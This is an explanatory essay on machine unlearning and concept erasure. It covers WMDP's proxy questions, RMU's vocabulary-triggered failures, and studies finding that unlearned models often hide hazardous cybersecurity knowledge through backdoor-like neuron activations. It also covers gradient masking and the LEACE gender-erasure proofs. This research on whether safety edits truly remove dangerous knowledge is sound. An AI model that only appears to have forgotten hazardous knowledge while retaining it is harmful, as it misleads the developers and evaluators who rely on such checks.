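WMDP treats its own biology questions as hazardous and MMLU's virology questions as harmless, but both sets are safe enough to publish. WMDP leaves out the sensitive material, so its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, which is why the name includes the word "proxy". A method that removed only the details too dangerous to publish would therefore leave the model's WMDP score at about 63.7 percent, which would count as a failure on the benchmark.

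One defence of the proxy is that a model that can't answer the published questions probably can't answer the dangerous ones either, which is plausible if the dangerous knowledge builds on the published kind. A cautious developer may also be willing to lose some harmless knowledge for a safety margin. That margin is then part of what the model should unlearn, and someone has to decide how wide it should be. A company that runs a general chatbot might accept losing most of the model's knowledge of virology, but a hospital or a vaccine laboratory would have no use for such a model.

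Experts who agree on all the biology could still disagree about which knowledge is hazardous, because the same fact can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. The two uses overlap even more in cybersecurity, where testing one's own network for weaknesses involves much of what an attacker does. A weight edit applies to every user, so it cannot treat legitimate users and attackers differently, as a system could if it had information about who was asking and why.

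The danger may also come from combining facts that are harmless separately. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists the dual-use nature of knowledge and compositional generalisation (putting familiar pieces together in new ways) among the open problems in limiting what models can do. Removal is harder here than for the family facts because many combinations of ordinary facts may help with a weapon, and nobody can list them all. A developer could remove enough facts to rule out every dangerous combination, but the model would also lose much of its biology and chemistry. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), a paper on the limits of unlearning in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, says that some of these problems may need other approaches.

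### One changed answer

Virology is close to RMU's target, so damage there is not surprising. Thaker and colleagues found that RMU could also cause failures on questions unrelated to viruses. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced a randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19, which appears often in the forget texts. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", since the new option might be a correct answer to them.

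The change should make a question easier, if anything, because a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most exam questions. The original Zephyr-7B generally scored higher after it. The RMU model lost about 28 points over all subjects and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to chance. The drops in college chemistry and virology were smaller, but its virology score was already near chance before the change.

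The loss function suggests why. The activations at each position in a text depend on the positions before it, and the model picks its answer after processing all four options. If "SARS-CoV-2" is enough to push activations towards the random vector, the disturbance can spread to the position where the model picks a letter. The model may then fail to give the right answer even though it retains the relevant knowledge. On this account, RMU responds to certain vocabulary, so one word from the forget texts can trigger it in a question about something else. A user might do this by accident, for instance by asking about a rental contract with a clause on Covid-19.

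Thaker and colleagues ran the same test on a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to keep its new behaviour even when its activations are disturbed. This version scored below chance in every subject. Perhaps the extra training made the switch more sensitive. The model might also have scored below chance because it tended to choose "SARS-CoV-2", an option that is always wrong. Counting how often it chose that option would help distinguish these explanations.

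The original model's scores show that unlearning caused the drop, but not that the drop depends on the forget vocabulary. Unlearning could have made the model fragile in general, so that any out-of-place answer would lower its scores. As another control, researchers could repeat the swap with an equally odd term from a field outside the forget set, such as the name of a mineral or chess opening. If the scores held up, the switch would be the better explanation.

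### The phrase above the questions

ECO, which garbles the prompts that its classifier flags, reportedly achieved the best results to date on WMDP, but Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to rely on a cue in the test's formatting. The testing software adds a line above each question naming its topic. The harmless questions mostly came from MMLU subjects with "college" in their names, and the hazardous ones did not, so the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37 percent, worse than a coin toss.

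This happened because Liu and colleagues, in the first version of their paper, trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget texts. Using the forget texts doesn't solve the problem either. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the articles that WMDP supplies, and it did no better than chance on the test questions, probably because scientific articles look so different from exam questions.

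They then trained the filter on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half. With the filter in front of the unchanged model, the hazardous biology score fell to 31.7 percent, almost the same as with RMU, but the virology score stayed at 49.4 percent and the computer security score at 66 percent. The filter reduced the hazardous cybersecurity score much less than RMU did, to 39.8 percent. It also blocked some harmless questions, so the general knowledge score fell to 54.1 percent.

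The biology result shows that RMU's damage to virology was avoidable on this benchmark, since a filter can block one set of questions and leave the other nearly intact. The result may not generalize, because different people wrote the two sets for different purposes, and the classifier may have separated them by style or difficulty as much as by danger. ECO's reliance on the word "college" is a reason to suspect this. In a fairer test, the same experts would write pairs of questions in the same style, one on each side of the border between hazardous and harmless knowledge, after agreeing on where that border is.

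### What 23 unlearned models retained

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside publicly available models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Their post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers and appeared on the company's Alignment Science blog in November 2026.

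Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a test of 23 models that had undergone unlearning, using WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Many of the models seemed to have forgotten the material, with accuracy close to guessing and general ability intact. In the usual test, a model picks a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

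Choosing a letter takes more steps than ranking answers. The model has to compare four options, pick one and match it to the right letter. A disturbance at any of these steps can ruin the result even if the model still links the question to the correct answer. The *Harry Potter* model showed the opposite pattern, with its remaining knowledge appearing in multiple choice. In both cases unlearning looked successful on the usual test but much less so on a different one. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also reports that unlearning can look successful on standard tests while changed questions give a different result.

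Shone and Dunlap give two accounts of how the suppression works, and both depend on how a neuron changes the model's running representation of the text. Each neuron in the layers they studied has one fixed vector, which it adds to this representation when active, multiplied by the strength of its activation. A neuron that fires 50 times more strongly therefore adds 50 times as much of the same vector, whether or not that helps the answer.

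Their first explanation covers the methods that do best on the standard test. They compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. After unlearning, certain neurons fire between 20 and 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text and stay weak on other text. The extra activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. One would expect this pattern from a loss function like RMU's, which rewards a large fixed vector on forget texts and ordinary activations elsewhere. The pattern also fits the "SARS-CoV-2" result, though that experiment covered a different subject and examined only answers.

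The second account covers gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to make safeguards hard to undo. In these models the correct answer seems to form in the middle layers and disappear near the end. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026) that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, and TAR made them fire hundreds of times more strongly. Since these neurons aren't specific to cybersecurity, the damage reaches other text.

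These two mechanisms affect harmless knowledge differently. A backdoor should not affect the answer to a question about cooking as long as the question contains nothing that resembles the forget texts, but it will probably degrade the answer to a legitimate question about computer security. Suppression near the output may degrade the cooking answer too.

The backdoor does so well on the test, where a lower score counts as better forgetting, because the test covers facts that may not be in the texts the method trains on. Deleting only the facts in those texts would leave the other answers intact, so the score would stay fairly high. A switch that responds to anything resembling cybersecurity lowers the score on all the questions. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion: a technique that really erased the information might not do well on today's tests. If so, the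 benchmark has been rewarding developers for suppressing a topic rather than erasing the information.

The figure of 14 out of 23 is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails, because these were the models that happened to be public and several may come from the same method. The other nine could still have the knowledge, hidden in a way that this measure misses. As Infobae notes, the study looked at public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and it didn't test whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack.

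Ranking the correct answer first is also limited evidence of knowledge. The correct answer to an exam question is often the one that sounds most plausible, so a model with no training in cybersecurity might rank it first. Looking only at questions that the original model got right makes this more likely, because the most plausible-sounding answer is more often correct on those questions. The results lack a comparison with a model of the same design that never saw the material. If that model also ranked the correct answer first on, say, 45 percent of the selected questions, a score just over half would be very weak evidence of knowledge, but 80 percent would still be strong evidence.

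The evidence from the neurons doesn't depend on this comparison, and it makes hidden knowledge the more likely explanation for at least some of the models. Many other studies report that removed knowledge can come back. However, Feng, Xu and colleagues caution in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests put new information into the model. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, rightly notes that Shone and Dunlap's results concern particular models and methods and don't prove complete removal impossible.

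### Trying to spare what is shared

If the problem with RMU is that it disturbs everything near the target, a more selective method might help. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes one that changes only some features where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the model's representation. The paper criticises earlier methods of RMU's type for changing activations without regard to which features they affect.

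Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, address the same problem by changing the training updates. A sentence about a pathogen shares grammar and everyday words with other English sentences, so an update meant to remove knowledge of the pathogen changes these common parts too. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to identify what the texts have in common, and they remove those directions before calculating the update. For example, suppose an update of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along a shared direction and a component of 0.6 along a direction specific to the fact. Removing the shared component leaves an update of length 0.6 that should affect only the fact.

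Sparing shared directions should protect grammar well, since every sentence uses grammar. Virology is a harder case. Its directions count as shared only if they stand out in the analyzed texts, and if they do, the method will also spare any hazardous knowledge that relies on them. A better choice of directions can reduce accidental damage, but it can't separate the harmless and hazardous uses of a shared direction. Scores on virology and computer security, compared with the WMDP scores and reported separately from any overall average, would show whether either method has solved RMU's problem.

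Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps produce the word "John" both in the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and in the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes a single concept, the name, which two unrelated facts use. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1 percent of the time or less. Switching this neuron off to remove knowledge of the tool would also weaken an answer about the New Testament.

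Removing a single fact can also mean changing many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that 15 of the 18 facts in the study each took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. When Shone and Dunlap removed the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. A model without the fact would make roughly this kind of wrong but sensible guess. This is very different from an unlearned model that can't choose the right letter but still gives the right answer the highest probability. It is unclear whether anyone could remove a whole field this way, because the neurons for thousands of facts, at a hundred or more per fact, would overlap heavily with one another and with those used for the model's other knowledge.

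Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap doubt whether a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the forget texts, and suggest separating hazardous knowledge during training instead. Anthropic is developing such a method, GRAM, but warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

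## Biology in Wikipedia models: entanglement varied on purpose

RMU's damage to virology may have come from entanglement, from a retain set that did little to protect the subject, or from both. To measure how much of such damage comes from entanglement, researchers have to vary the entanglement and hold everything else constant.

### Choosing a more entangled forget set

The easier experiment keeps the model and changes what it has to forget. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, did this with image classifiers. They represent each image by the list of numbers that the network computes just before choosing a label. Their entanglement score compares the spread within the retain set R and the forget set S to the distance between the two sets:

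$$\text{ES}=\frac{V_R+V_S}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

V is a set's average squared distance from its own centre, μ_R and μ_S are the two centres, and μ is the centre of all the images. If V is 1 for both sets and their centres are at −1 and 1 on a line, with μ at 0, the score is 2/1 = 2. If the centres move to −2 and 2, the score falls to 2/4 = 0.5 because the sets overlap less.

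Zhao and colleagues picked forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. Every method matched the retrained model less closely when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images did very badly, probably because the wrong label spreads to retained images that the network represents in nearly the same way.

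However, the forget sets contain different images, which the model may have memorised to different degrees. Zhao and colleagues found that memorised images are also harder to unlearn, so this design can't fully isolate the effect of entanglement. The score may still be useful in practice, because a developer could compute it from the original model before unlearning starts. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) nevertheless groups this work with studies whose signs of difficulty appear only after unlearning.

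### Six models from one encyclopedia

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The unlearning target was biology, about 3.7 percent of the text. They counted medicine, chemistry and earth science as neighbours and everything else, such as geography and history, as the retain set.

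To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, a training technique from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next word, computes a gradient (how each weight should change to improve the prediction) and updates all its weights. Selective gradient masking first reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In these models it was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training then depends on the article:

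- For a biology article, the whole model makes the prediction, but the software sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part. Only that part learns from the article.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the software switches the reserved part off during the prediction. The rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- For the remaining articles, training is normal and all weights can change.

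Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part after training, which removed most of the biology. Wybitul and colleagues kept that part because they wanted models that contained biology knowledge but stored it with different degrees of separation. They used masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps.

They put the masked steps at the end because even a few spread throughout training would have separated biology strongly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who introduced this family of techniques in *Gradient Routing*, call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they let the word "California" train only one of the numbers in the model's running representation of the text. That number also came to stand for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not masked those words. Their explanation is that once one part of the model contains useful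 features, the model also uses them on related text, so other parts have less to learn.

Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation by turning each test passage into one vector, the average of the model's final-layer activations. Each subject then formed a cloud of points, and they compared the clouds in three ways. The first was Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, tests whether points from the same cloud are more alike on average than points from different clouds. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto a random line, pairs the points in order from lowest to highest and averages the squared gaps, repeating this for 512 lines.

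Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent masking, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups of models than to six even steps. Medicine and its related subjects also moved away from the retain set, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that these articles contain unlabelled biology, which the reserved part absorbed.

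### Less damage at the same level of forgetting

They then unlearned biology in every model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, emphasising words the model predicts confidently, while training normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation uses no biology text. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third method is RMU.

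A method that removes less knowledge usually also does less damage, so Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the probability of the correct next word had fallen by about a third on average (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). They measured damage as the rise in loss on the retain set.

Weighted gradient ascent did about a quarter as much collateral damage in the most separated models as in the model without masking. The results fell into the same two groups as the separation measures, 0 to 40 percent masking and 60 to 100 percent. RMU also did about a quarter as much damage in the most separated models, but its damage was tiny in every model, around a hundredth of that from weight divergence regularisation.

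With weight divergence regularisation, the most separated models cost only 1.3 times less, and the standard errors overlapped, so this result alone would be weak evidence of any effect. The method may benefit less from separation because it has no biology text to direct it. It can increase the distance by moving any weight, and the reserved part makes up only about 2 percent of the weights in each layer.

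The one exception under RMU was the model with 20 percent masking, which did about as well as the most separated models although the measures put it in the less separated group. With effects this small, this could be chance. The measures also may not capture something relevant, because they use the final layer, while RMU changes layers 5 to 7 of 16.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test, because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them during unlearning. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the unmasked model as in the separated ones. With weight divergence regularisation, the models ranked in the same order as before, but the errors overlapped again. With RMU, there was no clear order. So the experiment can't settle whether more separation would have protected virology from RMU, the question raised by the hazardous-knowledge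 results.

### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because changing how the models were trained may have changed other properties too. Masking gathers biology in a small part of the network, so it changed where biology is located as well as how separate it is. The rest of the model was also trained with a part switched off, which may have made it more robust to damage of any kind.

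To test the second possibility, researchers could run a control in which they send a random 3.7 percent of articles, on any subject, to the reserved part and then unlearn biology as before. The practice would be the better explanation if the damage from unlearning fell by as much as in the original experiment, and separation would be if it hardly fell.

The heavily masked models may also have known less biology before unlearning, because only the small reserved part learns from biology articles while masking is on. A rise of 0.4 from a higher starting loss isn't quite the same amount of forgetting as the same rise from a lower one. Each level of masking seems to have had only one model, and the error bars come from repeating the unlearning, not the training. Another six models might not show the same exception at 20 percent, or quite the same factor of four.

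This is still better evidence for the effect of entanglement than the earlier studies. All six models were trained on the same text and went through the same unlearning, which rules out the problem with Zhao and colleagues' forget sets, and all three methods worked better on the separated models. We can therefore be more confident of the effect's direction than of its size. The models are very small by current standards, and the experiment measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions about biology.

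### Protecting the neighbours directly

A developer who can't retrain the model can instead include the neighbours in the unlearning procedure. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tried this with a classifier that sorts photographs into 20 broad categories. The target was aquarium fish, and the neighbours were the four other kinds of fish in the dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on new photographs. SalUn and DELETE are existing unlearning methods.

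| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

After DELETE, the model had almost stopped recognising the other fish. These are only 4 of the 99 retained kinds, so an average over all 99 would hide the damage, as with RMU and virology.

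Cheng and colleagues' own method has two stages. The first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on unrelated photographs steady, and lets performance on other fish get worse. The second restores performance on the other fish by computing the update that would help most and removing the components that would change the loss on aquarium fish or unrelated photographs. It also keeps the whole distribution of losses close to where the first stage left it, because the model could otherwise recognise some aquarium fish again while a higher loss on others kept the average the same.

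The result shows that the method can avoid much of the damage to neighbours when it has examples of them. This was harder with other targets. On photographs of celebrities, where the target and its neighbours differed only in apparent age and glasses, accuracy fell from 81 to 25 percent on the target, but also from 90 to 75 percent on the neighbours.

Cheng and colleagues also depart from the retraining standard by aiming for the lowest possible accuracy on the target. A classifier retrained without aquarium fish would still be trained on sharks and other fish, and would probably put many goldfish in the fish category. To avoid this while still recognising sharks, the model has to learn an extra rule, which requires more separation than retraining would produce.

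### Whether knowing the location helps

Masking also gathers the target in one place, so knowing that place might be enough to unlearn it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using TOFU's invented authors. They first trained a model on 180 authors using all its weights. Then they taught it the other 20 but let only a random tenth of the neurons' output vectors change. They therefore knew which part of the model had learned the 20 authors, and could try to unlearn them by changing either that part or an equally large random part elsewhere.

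Across four unlearning methods and two models, the correct part gave no reliable advantage. With NPO on Llama, for example, the trade-off between forgetting and retention scored 0.619 in the correct part and 0.625 in the random one. Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a small benefit, but they should have revealed a large one.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It used masking to store the personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods barely targeted those weights. The best of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for targeting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It made the models forget email addresses about as well as SimNPO did, while preserving more of their general ability. Its models also leaked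 the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO was equally resistant to leaks after this training.

The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. Boglioni and colleagues did not run their simple method on an equally large set of wrong weights, so some of its success may come from the formula or from changing fewer weights. They also stored the forgotten people and the retained people in separate weights, whereas in Lee and colleagues' models the correct part had already been used to learn the 180 retained authors. Knowing where the target is stored may therefore help mainly when those weights store nothing that must be kept. If so, the benefit would come from low entanglement, and knowing the location would help little in an ordinary model.

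*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) adds another reason for doubt. The experiment inserted facts into known parts of a 7-billion-parameter model, and a detection method identified the right part in 17 of 18 test pairs. But changing the small added LoRA matrices worked better than changing the model's main weights for 35 of 36 targets. Intervening where the fact was stored was therefore the better choice for only 17 of the 36.

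### The price of separating in advance

Shilov and colleagues estimate that a model trained with selective gradient masking needs only 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. The removal also lasts longer than with RMU. After they deleted the reserved part, further training took 350 steps to restore biology to its original level, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A developer could also keep both versions of the model and give the complete one to a hospital or vaccine laboratory.

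The larger drawback is that someone has to choose the target and label the text before training starts. Hazardous knowledge is hard to label. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 percent of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Absorption makes missed labels less serious. In a test that removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on about 1 million tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

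A disadvantage of absorption is that it also takes in whatever resembles the target. Cloud and colleagues reserved part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model for 20 words connected with virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting that part raised the loss on hazardous biology texts by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. After additional training on two of the hazardous texts, the loss on such texts was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

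This approach doesn't work for requests that arrive after training, such as a singer asking for a song to be removed or a person withdrawing consent. Even for a target chosen in advance, Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may reduce the damage to other abilities that depend on the removed one, not that it prevents it.

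## Gender in language representations: a proof of removal and what it leaves

The biology experiments could only test afterwards how much of the target was gone. For gender, researchers can prove that a certain kind of removal has worked. The method, linear concept erasure, edits a model's representations of words or texts without changing its weights. A recruiter might use it in software that reads job applications, so that a classifier working from the representations can't use an applicant's gender. But gender is correlated with much else in these texts, including occupation, which the recruiter needs the software to keep.

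### A gender direction in word vectors

Early work concerned word embeddings, which give every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction, and the position of a word like "nurse" along it shows which gender the word is more associated with. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two attempts to remove this association. Bolukbasi et al. (2016) set the component along the gender direction to zero for all words except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". Zhao et al. (2018) trained new vectors, GN-GloVe, with most of the gender information in the last number of each vector, which a user could then drop. Later researchers similarly reserved part of a network for biology.

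Both methods greatly reduced the lean along the gender direction without hurting the vectors' performance on standard tests of word similarity. Gonen and Goldberg then checked whether the other directions still revealed a word's original lean. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly before the change, half towards each gender, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows the percentage of words that each test assigned to their original gender. Guessing would give about 50%.

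| Vectors | Clustering: before / after | Classifier: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9 / 92.5 | 98.25 / 88.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 100 / 85.6 | 98.65 / 96.53 |

Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also used to be closer to "she". These tests used the most gendered words, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

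It is also unclear how much of this should be removed. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are close partly because the jobs are similar, and separating their vectors to hide the gender association they share would make the vectors worse at representing what the words mean. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a classifier for job applications could learn from such groups of words to prefer men, without using the gender direction.

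### From repeated projection to a theorem

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations, then projects them onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes the direction the classifier relied on. Because several directions carry part of the information, a new classifier can often still predict gender better than chance, so the method repeats both steps many times.

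Each round can also remove something useful. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the direction from the average vector of one gender to the average vector of the other. They found that this single projection gave about as much protection as 35 rounds and disturbed the rest of the space less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works and found the smallest edit that achieves it. Let X be the representation and Z the gender label, coded as 0 or 1. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor w·X + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives everyone the same output. This has to hold for every convex loss, meaning one for which the average cost of several predictions is never below the cost of their average. Squared error and the loss used in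 logistic regression are both convex. Belrose and colleagues prove that

$$X \text{ linearly guards } Z \iff \mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0] \iff \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0$$

The second equivalence holds because the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages, where p is the share of people with Z = 1. For the first, suppose that women and men have the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output is then the same for both genders. Because the loss is convex, always predicting that average gives an expected loss no higher than the original predictor's, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant.

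Many edits bring the covariance to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the representations. For a concept with two categories, it can be written as

$$r(x)=x-\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a}\,a,\qquad a=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$$

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix of X. This version of the formula assumes that Σ has an inverse. The vector a is the direction in which the average representation changes with gender. The fraction measures how far x lies in that direction, allowing for correlations among the numbers in x, and the formula subtracts the fraction times a from x.

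Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with a profession and one of two genders, using representations from the language model BERT. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, a result supported by a theorem, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

### Nurses and mechanics

A small example shows what the theorem leaves open. Let gender g be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let occupation o be +1 for nurses and −1 for mechanics. Half the people are women, half are nurses, and the correlation between g and o is 0.8, so 90 percent of the women are nurses and 90 percent of the men are mechanics. The representation is the pair (g, o).

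The covariance of this pair with g is a = (1, 0.8), and Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Multiplying a by Σ⁻¹ gives (1, 0), so the fraction in the formula equals g. LEACE therefore returns

$$(g,o)-g\,(1,\,0.8)=(0,\;o-0.8g)$$

| Person | Share of people | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Male mechanic | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) |
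| Male nurse | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| Female mechanic | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) |

The second number now averages zero for women (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8) and for men, so a logistic regression trained to predict gender from it would give everyone a probability of 50 percent.

However, the four kinds of people still have different values, which are, from lowest to highest, those of a female mechanic, a male mechanic, a female nurse and a male nurse. The genders alternate, so a non-linear classifier with three cut-off points can identify everyone's gender. LEACE has destroyed no information in this example, because the one remaining number determines both g and o.

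Even a linear rule can do well if we count correct guesses. A cut-off at zero separates nurses from mechanics perfectly, so guessing that every nurse is a woman and every mechanic a man is right 90 percent of the time. The theorem still holds because a convex loss also depends on the size of each error, and the people this rule gets wrong are nine times as far from zero as the others. Belrose and colleagues' summary that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is true only if detection is measured by such a loss.

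The edit also weakens the correlation between the second number and occupation, from 1 to 0.6 (a covariance of 0.36 divided by a standard deviation of 0.6). The cut-off at zero still identifies every occupation correctly in this example, but real representations are noisier. If the second number also contained normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off would identify about 98 percent of occupations correctly before LEACE and about 69 percent afterwards. Accuracy would fall because LEACE leaves most nurses and mechanics only 0.4 apart, instead of 2.

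### A fair classifier that starts to use gender

Researchers usually remove a concept to keep it from influencing another task, and the two are often correlated. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear classifier trained to predict gender can also rely on features of the main task. This can happen even when the gender features alone would let it classify everyone correctly, because using both kinds of feature separates the two groups by a wider margin. When nullspace projection removes the direction this classifier found, it damages the task features or mixes them with gender.

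To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with "clean" classifiers, which didn't use the concept because all their training examples had the same value of it. Successful removal should therefore have left their behaviour unchanged. In one of the four datasets, the task was to decide whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the concept was the author's gender. The others paired sentiment with race, contradiction between two sentences with negation words, and the presence of number words with sentence length. The researchers varied how often the task and concept labels agreed, from 50 percent, which means no correlation, towards 100 percent.

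Whenever the labels were correlated, nullspace projection eventually reduced accuracy to below 60 percent on both tweet tasks and to chance on the contradiction task. Some of this damage comes from repetition alone, since each round removes another direction. On the number-word task, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation, but sooner when the correlation was higher.

Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues looked at the round in which accuracy began to drop on the number-word task with 80 percent agreement. In that round, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal started.

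They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that an opposing classifier can't predict the concept. On tweets, the resulting classifier relied on gender about as much as one trained normally.

Kumar and colleagues didn't test LEACE, which takes one step and doesn't train a classifier to find the direction. It can't cause the collapse that comes from repetition, but it can still make a classifier start using gender. In the example, a classifier that uses only the second number gives every nurse a score of 1 before the edit. Afterwards, it gives female nurses 0.2 and male nurses 1.8. Kumar and colleagues say a reasonable removal method should never cause this kind of change.

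### Gender within an occupation

This follows from the guarantee in general. Before the edit, women and men have different average scores partly because more of the women are nurses. LEACE has to make the two averages equal. If nurses and mechanics still differ on average after the edit, LEACE can only do this by introducing or changing a gender difference within the occupations to cancel the difference between them.

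*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a task and a concept each have two values and are correlated, a representation that keeps a linear signal about the task can linearly guard the concept over everyone or separately within each task label, but not both. In the example, someone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell whether that person is a woman or a man with a single cut-off anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8.

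In the BERT experiment, Belrose and colleagues measured fairness by comparing how often the profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose slightly, to 78.1 percent, and the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. The theorem allows this because it covers the averages for all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men within a profession.

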